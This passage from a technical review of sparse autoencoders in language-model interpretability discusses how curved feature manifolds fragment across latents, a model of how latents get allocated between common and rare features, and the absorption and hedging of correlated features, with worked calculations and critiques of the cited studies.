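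By the dimensions listed for each type, the benchmark's 48 shapes together need about 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available. The 1,600 ellipses, by contrast, needed 3,200 dimensions and had 200. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as needing more dimensions than there are, so by their definition the 48 shapes are not in superposition. A suitable linear map could read every shape's coordinates without interference from the others, so a shortage of dimensions can't have forced the SAEs to fragment the shapes. The choice of k, the surplus of latents (about 11 per shape) and the ban on negative activations are more likely causes.

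### Grouping latents by when they fire

When an SAE has split a manifold across several latents, a researcher who doesn't know the true shapes must work out which latents belong together. Counting how often latents fire together is a crude test, because some latents fire on almost everything, and two latents may fire together only because each tends to fire with a third. For example, a latent for Tuesday and one for meetings might often fire together because both are common in text about office schedules.

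Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many small interacting parts. They record each latent as s = 1 if it is active and s = −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability proportional to

exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together after controlling for all the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. In the example, the coupling between Tuesday and meetings would be close to zero if a latent for office schedules explained why they fire together.

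After fitting the couplings, the researchers ignore their signs and use a standard clustering algorithm to find groups of strongly coupled latents. They keep a group if its activations occupy only a few dimensions. The signs then indicate how the SAE has represented the manifold:

| Representation | Latents used | Active on a single point | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About one per dimension | All of them | Mostly positive |
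| Shattering | Many | One or a few, different in each region | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many | Several, in overlapping sets | Mixed |

On the synthetic data, this grouping recovered the shapes even from SAEs that had not captured them. The signs are less reliable for small groups. If four non-negative latents at right angles represent a circle, the latents in each of the four neighbouring pairs fire together, while those in each of the two opposite pairs exclude each other. The couplings are then mixed, as in dilution, although no perpendicular set of non-negative latents could represent the circle more compactly.

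### The same test on Llama

For the language-model test, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of text, again using layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five designs (L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For every design except L1, they set the number of active latents to 64, 128 or 256. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, which were 16 of the 25 listed.

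None of the designs appeared to capture the manifolds compactly. As the researchers allowed more latents, the share of a manifold's variance that the latents recovered kept rising, and it levelled off only after their number was well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping regions of a manifold. On the years, for example, some fired on years with the same final digit, while others indicated the decade. The researchers conclude that all of these SAEs were in the dilution regime.

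That conclusion is plausible, but the main result is an average over manifolds and designs, which could hide exceptions. Some of the extra latents may also be there because activations can't be negative, which can double the number needed when the directions are perpendicular. In the benchmark, dilution appeared when k was too large for the data. Nobody knows how many features are active in a Llama activation, so a k of 64 may already be too large. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the cause is a poor choice of k or a general limitation of SAEs.

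The comparison of grouping methods gives clearer results, but it is small. Bhalla and colleagues chose three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, and tested which similarity measures sorted the nine into the right groups. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, did so most clearly. The cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between activation strengths both failed.

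This seems to contradict the 2024 work, which found weekdays in GPT-2 by decoder cosine. Both results make sense if the SAEs divided their circles differently. With 24 latents on a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, so the whole group can be linked neighbour by neighbour. With four, neighbours have a cosine of zero, so cosine similarity doesn't link them. The way the latents were selected may also have made cosine less effective for grouping them. The greedy procedure that Bhalla and colleagues use elsewhere picks each new latent to explain variance that the earlier ones left unexplained, so it tends to pick latents that point in different directions.

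They also ran the Ising method on a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still consider grouping latents after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the boundaries between groups unclear.

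### Does geometry explain earlier failures?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that three disappointing results with SAEs come from reading curved features as single directions: latents are unstable between training runs, steering a model with individual latents works poorly, and latents are difficult to label automatically. Their evidence differs a good deal between the three.

Instability has the most support. Decoder directions from SAEs of different designs matched poorly, but their activations matched well on points from a single manifold. Some agreement is inevitable, however, because SAEs that reconstruct the same points accurately must preserve much of the same geometry. The reproducible space that Gerasimov and colleagues found is separate evidence, but the unstable latents they found contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. That doesn't fit the weekday circle,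 which Mistral and Llama use in their computations. Arbitrary divisions of manifolds may explain part of the instability, but the most important manifolds are probably not its main source.

The explanation for steering is still a conjecture. A push along one decoder direction would move a point off a curved shape, and Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving along the shape changes the output smoothly. But they moved activations along the main directions of variation in the data and did not compare this with steering by individual SAE latents. Such a comparison would have to use pushes of the same size, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

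The temperature example shows that examining latents one at a time can miss the connection between them, but not that it produces false labels, which is what the researchers claim. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the company where many of them work, describes one latent labelled as cold weather and its effects, and another labelled as extreme heat. Each label is accurate for its own region.

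### Blocks with positive and negative activations

In June 2026, an overlapping team tested whether a different design avoids the fragmentation. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, which divide their directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks rather than the number of active latents. These featurizers have no ReLU, so activations can be negative, and one block of two perpendicular directions can therefore represent a whole circle. For instance, the point at 210 degrees has activations of −0.87 and −0.5.

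One of the three versions in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* adds the same kind of group penalty as the earlier group SAE. On synthetic sums of straight and curved features, all three versions recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each feature's contribution, against about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. For each comparison, the TopK SAE could use its best latents, up to the number of directions in one block. Fel, Kowal and Byun note that removing the ReLU mattered in every version.

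This supports the explanation for why groups of two non-negative latents could not hold an ellipse. It also makes the score of 53 per cent harder to interpret. If a block has as many directions as a symmetric shape has dimensions, an SAE restricted to the same number of perpendicular latents can recover only half of the variance, even if it has not fragmented the shape. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the advantage of signed blocks than of how badly the SAE had divided the shapes.

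Fel and colleagues built the synthetic data to match the block model's assumptions, so the model was likely to succeed on it. Their tests on real networks used vision models. In the image model DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, one block covered curve orientations that are split across individual neurons and across SAE latents. The split across neurons is part of the network itself, so the block describes what the network represents but not how that representation is divided among its neurons.

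## Can curved features use up the capacity needed for rare ones?

Michaud and colleagues ran their circle experiment because they worried that SAEs might use latents to represent common manifolds instead of rare features. They also built a mathematical model to work out when this worry is justified.

### Sharing out the latents

Michaud and colleagues adapted the model from Brill (2024), whose *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* tries to explain why a neural network's error falls as a power law as the network grows. In that theory, data form clusters of very unequal size, and a network divides its limited capacity among them. In the adapted model, features replace the clusters and latents replace the capacity.

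Suppose feature i is present on a share p_i of inputs, and L_i(n_i) is the average loss on it when n_i latents represent it. An SAE with N latents then has to minimise

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where the n_i add up to N

The loss splits into one term per feature only under three assumptions:

- Each latent fires only when one particular feature is present.
- Its decoder direction lies in the space that this feature spans.
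- The spaces of different features are perpendicular.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate these assumptions. Features in superposition cannot all occupy perpendicular spaces, and interference between them can be large, as the experiment with 1,600 ellipses showed. Latents are also not always specific to one feature. In absorption, for example, a general feature's latent fails to activate because a more specific latent activates instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with the number of latents. The model may therefore become less accurate for larger SAEs, which are the ones it is meant to describe.

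In the simplest case, no features are curved. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. When present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and about λ if it has one. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further, so the best use of N latents is to represent the N most common features, and each added latent represents a new one.

To get a power law, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall with rank as

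p_i ∝ i^−(1+α)

The loss that more latents could still remove then shrinks as N^−α. With α = 0.5, four times as many latents halve it.

### Two regimes

For curved features, Michaud and colleagues assume that n latents leave a loss of n^−β. A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so there is always something to gain from another latent. One more latent on feature i lowers the total loss by about

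β p_i n_i^−(1+β)

If a curved feature with β = 0.05 is present on a tenth of inputs and already has 1,000 latents, adding another lowers the loss by 0.0000035. With λ = 0.1, giving a discrete feature of frequency p its first latent lowers the loss by 0.9p. The discrete feature is therefore the better use of a latent only if it occurs more than about once in 250,000 inputs.

At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. Setting the gains equal gives

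n_i ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

The rarest feature the SAE finds is the one whose share has dropped to about one latent. How many features it finds depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

If α is below β, γ is below 1 and the shares fall slowly with rank. The number of features found then grows in proportion to N, approaching (1 − γ)N. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, for example, an SAE of any size finds half as many features as it has latents. Michaud and colleagues call this regime benign.

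If β is below α, γ is above 1. The shares fall so quickly that the most common features keep fixed percentages of all latents, however large the SAE becomes. The number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents capture five times as many features. About a third of all latents go to the most common feature and an eighth to the next. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. The total loss still falls as a power law, N^−β, so a smooth scaling curve doesn't rule out this problem.

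A single curved feature can use up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated how an SAE would allocate its latents if the most common feature were a manifold with a small β and all the others were discrete, with the i-th feature's frequency proportional to i^−1.5. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features.

This figure is easy to check. Suppose β is 0.05, a latent removes the whole loss of a discrete feature, n latents go to the manifold and the SAE finds D features. The gains are equal when 0.05 × n^−1.05 = D^−1.5, and n + D must be close to N. Solving for different sizes gives:

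| Latents | Features found | Share of latents on the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,450 | 65% |
| 1 million | 108,000 | 89% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 97% |

The simulation calculates its results from assumed loss curves, without training an SAE of that size. It also assumes that the power law continues up to 97 million latents on one feature.

### How quickly do feature frequencies fall?

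The regime of a real SAE depends on α and β, which are both unknown. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. On a log-log plot of firing frequency against rank, the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They write that this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent stood for one feature. An α in that range and a β of 0.05 would put the SAEs in the pathological regime.

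This reading does not fit their definition, which makes frequencies proportional to i^−(1+α). The slope is then −(1 + α), so slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. Both are below any positive β, so the same measurements suggest the benign regime. The slip is easy to make because conventions for α differ. *SynthSAEBench* writes the default frequencies of its synthetic features as i^−α, where α is the slope without the minus sign. That default is a design choice motivated by power laws in natural data, and it does not help measure α in a language model.

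The corrected value is not reliable evidence for the benign regime either. The frequencies of all features add up to the average number of features present on an input. With a slope shallower than −1, this sum grows without limit as more features are included, so if there are very many features, the slope must become steeper at some point. The measurement covers only the first 10,000 latents, but the model's prediction for very large SAEs depends on the rarest features.

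Latents may not correspond to single features. If they did, and if SAEs learned the most common features first, the first 10,000 latents would represent the same features in both SAEs and the slopes should match. Tiling may be one reason they don't. If a feature present on 10 per cent of inputs has 1,000 latents, two of them active at a time, each fires on 0.02 per cent of inputs, so one common feature appears in the ranking as 1,000 rare ones. Michaud and colleagues warn that tiling, absorption and latents for combinations of features could all distort the estimate.

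Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, comes from the scaling laws of language models. If a language model learns separate skills in order of frequency, and each skill corresponds to a feature, the model's own loss should fall as a power of its size, with exponent α. Published exponents are 0.07 and 0.34. Brill's theory, which treats the clusters in data as random clusters on a lattice, predicts α = 1 for data with many dimensions.

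The table shows what each value would mean if β were 0.05.

| Basis for α | α | Features found with ten times the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, by the model's definition | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10 times as many |
| Language-model scaling, lower exponent | 0.07 | 9.6 times |
| Language-model scaling, higher exponent | 0.34 | 6.1 times |
| Gemma Scope slopes, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5.0 to 4.1 times |
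| Brill's theory | 1 | 3.3 times |

An α of 0.07 falls in the pathological regime but would do very little harm in practice, because the harm depends more on how far α exceeds β than on whether it does.

### How slowly does the loss on a curved feature fall?

The value of 0.05 for β comes from the hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. It is probably too low, because it describes the total loss, which can't fall below 0.0975 at λ = 0.1 no matter how many latents there are. This minimum flattens the loss curve but doesn't affect the allocation, which depends only on how much more loss another latent can remove.

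On the circle, the removable part falls much faster. In the earlier calculation with ideal activations, the excess penalty was 3.3/n², so β is 2. The excess depends on the square of the angle between neighbouring directions, and this angle shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. By the same reasoning, β is 1 for an ordinary sphere and 2/7 (about 0.29) for a sphere in eight dimensions. A trained encoder may do worse, but circles such as the weekdays are still unlikely to absorb millions of latents, and the danger comes from curved features that span many dimensions.

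Michaud and colleagues' strongest evidence against the pathological regime is their experiment with thick shells, where the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. A curved feature would then use a fixed number of latents, such as 16 for eight dimensions. An SAE with 16,000 latents could represent 1,000 such features, and one with 160,000 could represent 10,000. Each curved feature would take up many latents, but the number of features found would still grow in proportion to the size of the SAE.

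Michaud and colleagues consider the shells more realistic than hollow spheres, but the plateau may depend on the encoder and on where the model represents intensity. By the earlier analysis, a TopK SAE should keep tiling a thick shell. A ReLU SAE should too if the intensity also appears along a separate direction, as it seems to for the weekdays. Michaud and colleagues are also unsure about manifolds that "ripple", which have few dimensions themselves but wind through many dimensions of the activation space. If an SAE used two latents for each of those dimensions, a single rippling manifold could take up many latents before its loss levelled off.

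### Looking for crowded directions

A more direct check, which needs neither exponent, is to compare the latents' decoder directions. If hundreds of latents tile one circle, each should have a neighbour whose direction has a cosine similarity near 1 with its own. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high.

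Some of the SAEs had a small group of 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined this group in an SAE with 262,000 latents and found that each latent's nearest neighbour was dead. These neighbours didn't fire once in more than 250 million tokens, so they can't be tiling anything. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether these characters lie on a manifold that the SAE began to tile in training, until the sparsity penalty eliminated one latent of each pair.

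The result was different for the image-recognition network InceptionV1. In a ReLU SAE with 7,680 latents, trained on one of the network's layers with an L1 penalty, a meaningful fraction of the latents had a very close neighbour. This could be tiling or plain duplication, because an L1 penalty barely discourages copies. One latent with an activation of 1 has the same penalty and the same reconstruction as two identical latents with activations of 0.5. An L0 penalty, which Gemma Scope's SAEs use, would be twice as large for the two copies. The difference between the two results may therefore come from the penalty rather than from the networks.

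The test is also weakest for features with more dimensions, where tiling would be most harmful. On a circle, 26 evenly spaced latents give neighbours a cosine above 0.97. In eight dimensions, even 10,000 random directions don't reach that level. The nearest neighbour is typically about 20 degrees away, a cosine of 0.94, and evenly spread directions would be further apart. The Gemma Scope result is therefore good evidence against hundreds of active latents on a single circle, but thousands could cover a sphere in eight dimensions without being detected. Bhalla and colleagues found a related problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where decoder cosines did not show which latents belonged to the same manifold.

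Michaud and colleagues say they have not resolved whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime. They present the paper mainly as a way of framing the problem.

### Later measurements

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how reconstruction improves with the number of latents in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models. It compared SAEs at the same sparsity, usually with 50 active latents. At most layers, only two sizes were available for all comparisons. Three layers of the smaller model had enough sizes to fit a power law plus a constant, which represents the error that more latents cannot remove. Leaving out the constant lowered the estimated exponent from 0.38–0.40 to 0.12–0.23.

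In the allocation model, the total loss falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β. Even the plain estimates are above 0.05, so a β that low does not seem to set the exponent for these SAEs. The comparison is only approximate, because Zaher and colleagues measured reconstruction error without the sparsity penalty. The largest SAEs were probably also undertrained, but more training should raise the exponent.

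These measurements still can't show which regime the SAEs are in. An exponent of 0.4 would fit equally well if the SAEs keep finding rarer features (α = 0.4 and a larger β) or if they keep tiling common manifolds (β = 0.4 and a larger α). Zaher and colleagues did not count how many latents each feature received.

They also trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions, varying the manifolds' dimension and curvature independently. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature alone explained 9 per cent. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest size. This supports the idea that β depends mainly on dimension, but each SAE had only one manifold to represent, so the experiment did not test how an SAE divides its capacity between features.

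*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that many latents in larger SAEs are more selective versions of existing ones rather than new concepts. Tiling would produce this pattern, but so would splitting an ordinary category into subcategories, such as punctuation into commas and full stops. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested SAEs on a small network that had learned to tell whether groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With a sufficiently strong L1 penalty, the number of features that the SAEs appeared to find levelled off as the SAEs grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising, although the task had a limited number of meaningful features. Growth in the number of distinct latents therefore does not by itself show that an SAE is discovering more of what a network represents.

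### The observation that would decide it

The model makes different predictions for how many latents a common manifold receives as the SAE grows:

- In the pathological regime, the number grows in proportion to N.
- In the benign regime, it grows as N^γ, with γ below 1, so the manifold's share of the latents falls.
- If the loss on the manifold levels off, as on the thick shells, the number stops growing.

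A researcher could test this on known manifolds, such as weekdays, years and colours, with SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer. For some layers, Gemma Scope has SAEs with 16,000 to about a million latents, a factor of 64. In the pathological regime, a manifold with 20 latents in the smallest SAE would have 1,280 in the largest. In the benign regime with α = 0.5 and β = 2, it would have 160. If it had already reached a plateau, it would still have 20.

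The count should include only live latents, and the researcher would have to group them by when they fire, since decoder cosines can miss members of a group. Some of the manifolds should have many dimensions, because a plateau on the weekday circle would be weak evidence about the features most likely to cause trouble. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama, but this is only a partial step because they did not show how the number of latents per manifold changes with the size of the SAE.

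## Does a sparse autoencoder separate features that occur together?

Michaud and colleagues' allocation model assumes that each latent fires for only one feature. But whenever two features occur together, an SAE's L1 penalty favors latents that fire for both.

Suppose two perpendicular features, with directions v₁ and v₂, are both present at strength 1, so the input is v₁ + v₂. Two separate latents reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing midway between v₁ and v₂ reconstructs it with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single latent has a 29 per cent lower L1 penalty. An L0 penalty or a small k also favours it, because it uses one latent instead of two. The L1 SAE tiled the circle because doing so lowered its penalty in a similar way.

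### Two colours and two shapes

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs learn what this incentive favours. Their data imitate objects with a colour and a shape, an example from Chris Olah. There are two colours, say red and green, and two shapes, say triangle and circle. Every input has exactly one colour and one shape, all four combinations are equally common, and each feature's strength lies between 0 and 1.

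They first trained the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network put the two colours in opposite directions, and the two shapes in opposite directions at right angles to the colours. For example, red might be (1, 0), green (−1, 0), triangle (0, 1) and circle (0, −1). They then trained SAEs on the network's hidden activations, with one latent for each feature.

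In the first version of the data, the colour and the shape always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, such as one for red triangles and one for red circles. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any of the true features. The researchers varied the learning rate and the penalty over two orders of magnitude, and only one combination produced an SAE that mostly matched the true features.

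In the second version, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly, which surprised the researchers. They also tried penalizing cosine similarity between decoder directions, but this didn't help because the four diagonals are separated by the same angles as the four true features.

The L1 penalty is lower for diagonal latents in both versions. If the colour and the shape both have strength A, separate latents have activations that sum to 2A, while a single diagonal latent has an activation of 1.41A. If the strengths are a and b, the separate activations sum to a + b, which averages 1. The diagonal activations are (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, which sum to √2 times the larger strength. This sum averages 0.94, so the penalty is still slightly lower for the diagonals.

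Pairs are arguably the natural features of data in which every input is a pair. Anders and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which 75 per cent of inputs contained a single feature and 25 per cent contained a pair. More of the SAEs found the true features, but others still learned combinations, with no clear pattern in which settings led to this. The researchers attributed the combinations to the L1 penalty.

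The penalty can't be the whole reason in this variant. Representing a single feature of strength a takes an activation of a with its own latent, but two activations that sum to 1.41a with the diagonals. Across all inputs, the activations sum to an average of 0.63 with the true features and 0.77 with the diagonals. The true features have the lower penalty whenever more than about 22 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. The SAEs that learned combinations therefore probably got stuck during training.

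Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, noticed that many SAEs in the first version had not reached the best solution for their own loss. He wondered whether they had too few parameters to escape from poor solutions. Anders replied that, in preliminary results, larger SAEs with more features to find got stuck less often.

### When is a label a true feature?

Other readers questioned whether the SAEs had failed. One pointed out that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and that the SAE is trained only on the points, without being given the axes the experimenters used to generate them, so it succeeds if it finds four directions that describe the points well. Another argued that the data give a reason to prefer the diagonals. In the first version, all the points lie on the two diagonals of a square. In the second, they fill the square, and the reader took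 the diagonals to be its principal directions.

The objection is correct for the first version, because no input lies on the colour axis or the shape axis, and "one of four things is present" is a simpler description of the data than "one of two colours and one of two shapes".

The second version is less clear. A filled square has the same variance in every direction, so the diagonals are not principal components. The data also contain evidence of the original axes, because a point's position along one side of the square is independent of its position along the other. The two diagonal coordinates are not independent, since a point near a corner must lie close to the diagonal. A method that finds statistically independent components would therefore return colours and shapes, while an SAE returns the diagonals because it favours small sums of activations.

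Anders agreed that another basis could have generated the same data, but argued that learning a different basis would still be a problem in a language model. An SAE might have latents for the word "the" in several contexts but none for "the" itself. In the toy data, adding and subtracting the diagonals recovers the true features, but he saw no similar way to recover "the".

He later conceded that the first data set's actual features were not the ones he had claimed, so the SAE had not really learned combinations. He wished he had gone straight to the second data set, though he had not considered the geometry of its hidden activations either. After another month of work, he doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the question.

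Statisticians would call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data and the stated assumptions determine a single answer. A direction that an experimenter labels as a feature is a true feature only if the data distinguish it from the alternatives. No method could separate two features that always occur together in the same ratio, but the data do distinguish features that sometimes occur alone. On the evenly filled circle, the data determine the plane but not the position of any latent within it. One should therefore check whether the labels are the best answer the data allow before counting a toy result as a failure.

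Two colours and two shapes are also unusual in having as many combinations as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features and 100 combinations, each present on 1 per cent of inputs. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when combinations are that rare. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge succeeded with 512 features, which supports this. But they averaged their score over all features, which could have hidden a failure on a few strongly correlated ones.

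### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

The incentive to combine is strongest when one feature implies another. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. Suppose v₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and v₂ the direction for the word "short", that the two are perpendicular, and that both have strength 1. On most words with S the input is v₁, and on "short" it is v₁ + v₂. An SAE with two latents can then lower its penalty as follows:

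1. It starts with one latent per feature. On "short", both have an activation of 1, for a sum of 2.
2. The second latent's decoder direction turns to the diagonal, (v₁ + v₂)/√2. With an activation of 1.41, this latent can now reconstruct "short" alone.
3. The first latent's encoder weights change from v₁ to v₁ − v₂. On "short" its reading is 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays silent.
4. On every other word with S, the first latent still has an activation of 1 and the second is silent, because its encoder responds only to v₂.

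The reconstruction is exact throughout, and the sum of activations on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1.41. This is called absorption, because the specific latent now represents the general feature's direction as well as its own. Absorption doesn't require a spare latent, as an occasional combination of two features would, because "short" never occurs without its S. It is also hard to notice from the examples on which the first latent fires, since all of those words do start with S.

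David Chanin and four co-authors found absorption in a language model before they reproduced it in toy data. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent that appears to detect words starting with S does not fire on "short". First letters make a good test because anyone can check the answer for each token, which is rarely possible for other features of a language model.

To measure absorption, *A is for Absorption* (2024) first looks for the latents that represent each letter by training classifiers limited to k latents. If adding a second latent makes the classifier much more accurate, the letter's feature has split into two. This happened for L, where one latent can represent the uppercase letter and another the lowercase. This kind of split is harmless because each latent still has a clear meaning. The absorption rate then measures how often the letter's latents fail on tokens where another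 latent represents the letter instead. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time. Both results fit the explanation above, because a larger SAE has more latents for specific words, and stronger pressure for sparsity increases the benefit of using one active latent instead of two.

### Absorption in toy data

The team then tested the explanation with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the SAE showed absorption. On inputs with both features, the first feature's latent did not activate, and the second's had an activation of 1.42, almost exactly the predicted √2. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

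One change made the data more realistic by letting the strength of the general feature vary a little. The general latent then sometimes fired weakly instead of not firing at all. With both features at strength 1, its activation was 0.20. It fell to 0.10 when the general feature had strength 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. The researchers call this partial absorption. It happens because the specific latent adds the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent has to supply the rest of the general feature. A latent in a language model might therefore activate weakly even when its feature is present at full strength.

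In the other change, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time. When both features were present, the general latent still fired under a weak penalty, with an activation of 0.61, but a penalty four times as strong stopped it from firing again. Absorption now causes an error when the specific feature occurs alone, because the diagonal latent can't reconstruct that feature by itself. In that case the diagonal latent had an activation of 0.70, so the reconstruction contained half of the specific feature and half of a general feature that wasn't there. When the penalty is strong, absorption lowers it by enough to outweigh this error.

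The first toy model has the same weakness as the colours and shapes example. With constant strengths, its two related features produce only the inputs v₁ and v₁ + v₂. An SAE that treats these as two mutually exclusive features describes them perfectly, and nothing in the data shows that this description is wrong. The evidence from Gemma Scope is stronger in this respect because a word's spelling does not depend on the SAE. The version of the toy model with varying strengths is also stronger, because the general feature then changes while the specific one stays the same.

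### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the general latent to have different encoder and decoder weights, because the encoder subtracts v₂ while the decoder direction remains v₁. The team therefore tried tied weights, which force each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction. If the specific latent still turned to the diagonal, both latents would fire on "short", and the reconstruction would contain too much of the general feature.

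In the toy data, the tied SAE recovered all four features. It also recovered all ten features in a nine-dimensional space, although its reconstruction was no longer exact. But when the researchers trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they still saw patterns that looked like absorption.

They suspected that the number of latents was the cause, since the toy SAEs had exactly one latent per true feature. Extra latents turned out not to matter for tied SAEs. With eight latents and four independent features, a tied SAE learned the four features and the other latents died. An ordinary SAE used its spare latents for a duplicate and a combination of two unrelated features. Each feature was present on 20 per cent of inputs, so any two occurred together by chance on 4 per cent, which was often enough to make a latent for the combination worthwhile.

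The tied SAE did mix features when it had too few latents and the features occurred together. The researchers gave it five latents for 20 perpendicular features, and it learned five of them cleanly when all the features were independent. They then made one unlearned feature occur whenever either of two learned features was present. The latents for those two learned features now also contained part of the unlearned feature, and a negative part of each other's feature. A penalty for overlapping directions could not have helped, because the five latents' directions were already perpendicular.

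The mixing was visible in the latents' activations, which clustered around several values because the missing feature sometimes occurred alone and made the latents fire weakly. When the researchers added a training term that discouraged these weak activations, the latents became clean again. In another version of the data, the same term produced clean latents but made the SAE drop the feature that contributed most to the error. The researchers could not get the method to work well on a language model, possibly because the clusters overlap there.

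### Too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the simplest case of this mixing, with one latent and two perpendicular features. They call the mixing hedging because the latent covers part of a feature that has no latent of its own.

In one experiment, feature 1 was present on a quarter of inputs, and feature 2 accompanied it a fifth of the time but never occurred alone. The latent learned mostly feature 1, with about a quarter as much of feature 2 mixed in. This ratio can be predicted. Suppose the latent's direction lies at an angle φ from feature 1 towards feature 2, the encoder uses the same direction, and there is no bias. On inputs that contain feature 1, the average squared error is

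0.8 sin²φ + 0.2 (1 − sin 2φ)

The first term is the error when feature 1 occurs alone, and the second is the error when both are present. The sum is smallest at tan 2φ = 0.5, which gives φ = 13.3 degrees and a ratio of 0.24. The error is 0.20 for the correct direction and 0.15 for the tilted one.

Reconstruction error therefore causes hedging, while the sparsity penalty causes absorption. A stronger penalty doesn't help here, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it is tilted. It can help when feature 2 also occurs alone, because a tilted latent then fires on those inputs too. In that version, an SAE with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 hedged and one with 0.1 did not. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent learned a negative amount of feature 2, and a stronger penalty made no difference. When they were independent, the latent was correct and the decoder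 bias contained the average amount of feature 2.

Adding latents to an SAE reduces hedging but can increase absorption, because specific features get their own latents, which can then absorb general features. Researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption, but Chanin and colleagues show that the smaller subsets of latents in these SAEs behave like very narrow SAEs and hedge more.

They also looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the existing one. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unchanged copy, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with how far they moved along random directions. The movement was greatest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was much smaller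 in larger SAEs, but still above the random level at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

The trend with size matches the toy model's prediction, but movement above the random level does not prove hedging. If eight latents tile a circle, adding a ninth would also make the others move, although each would be as accurate as before. The changes and the new latents may also both favour the directions in which a language model's activations vary most, which would raise the score above that of random directions.

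An SAE with too few latents also has to leave some features out. A feature without a latent adds about pg² to the error, where g is its strength and p is the share of inputs it is present on. At equal frequency, a feature that is twice as strong therefore adds four times as much error. In the experiment with 20 features and five latents, the tied SAE learned the five features with the largest pg², which included neither the strongest feature nor the most common one.

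This may explain occlusion, in which SAEs tend to capture features of higher magnitude, so a strong feature can hide a weaker one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports this effect in SAEs and reproduces it in toy models. The paper also reproduces over-splitting, in which an SAE divides what seems to be a single concept among many latents. A feature's magnitude does not measure its importance to the model, so an SAE might leave out a weak feature that an answer depends on.

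### Too few active latents

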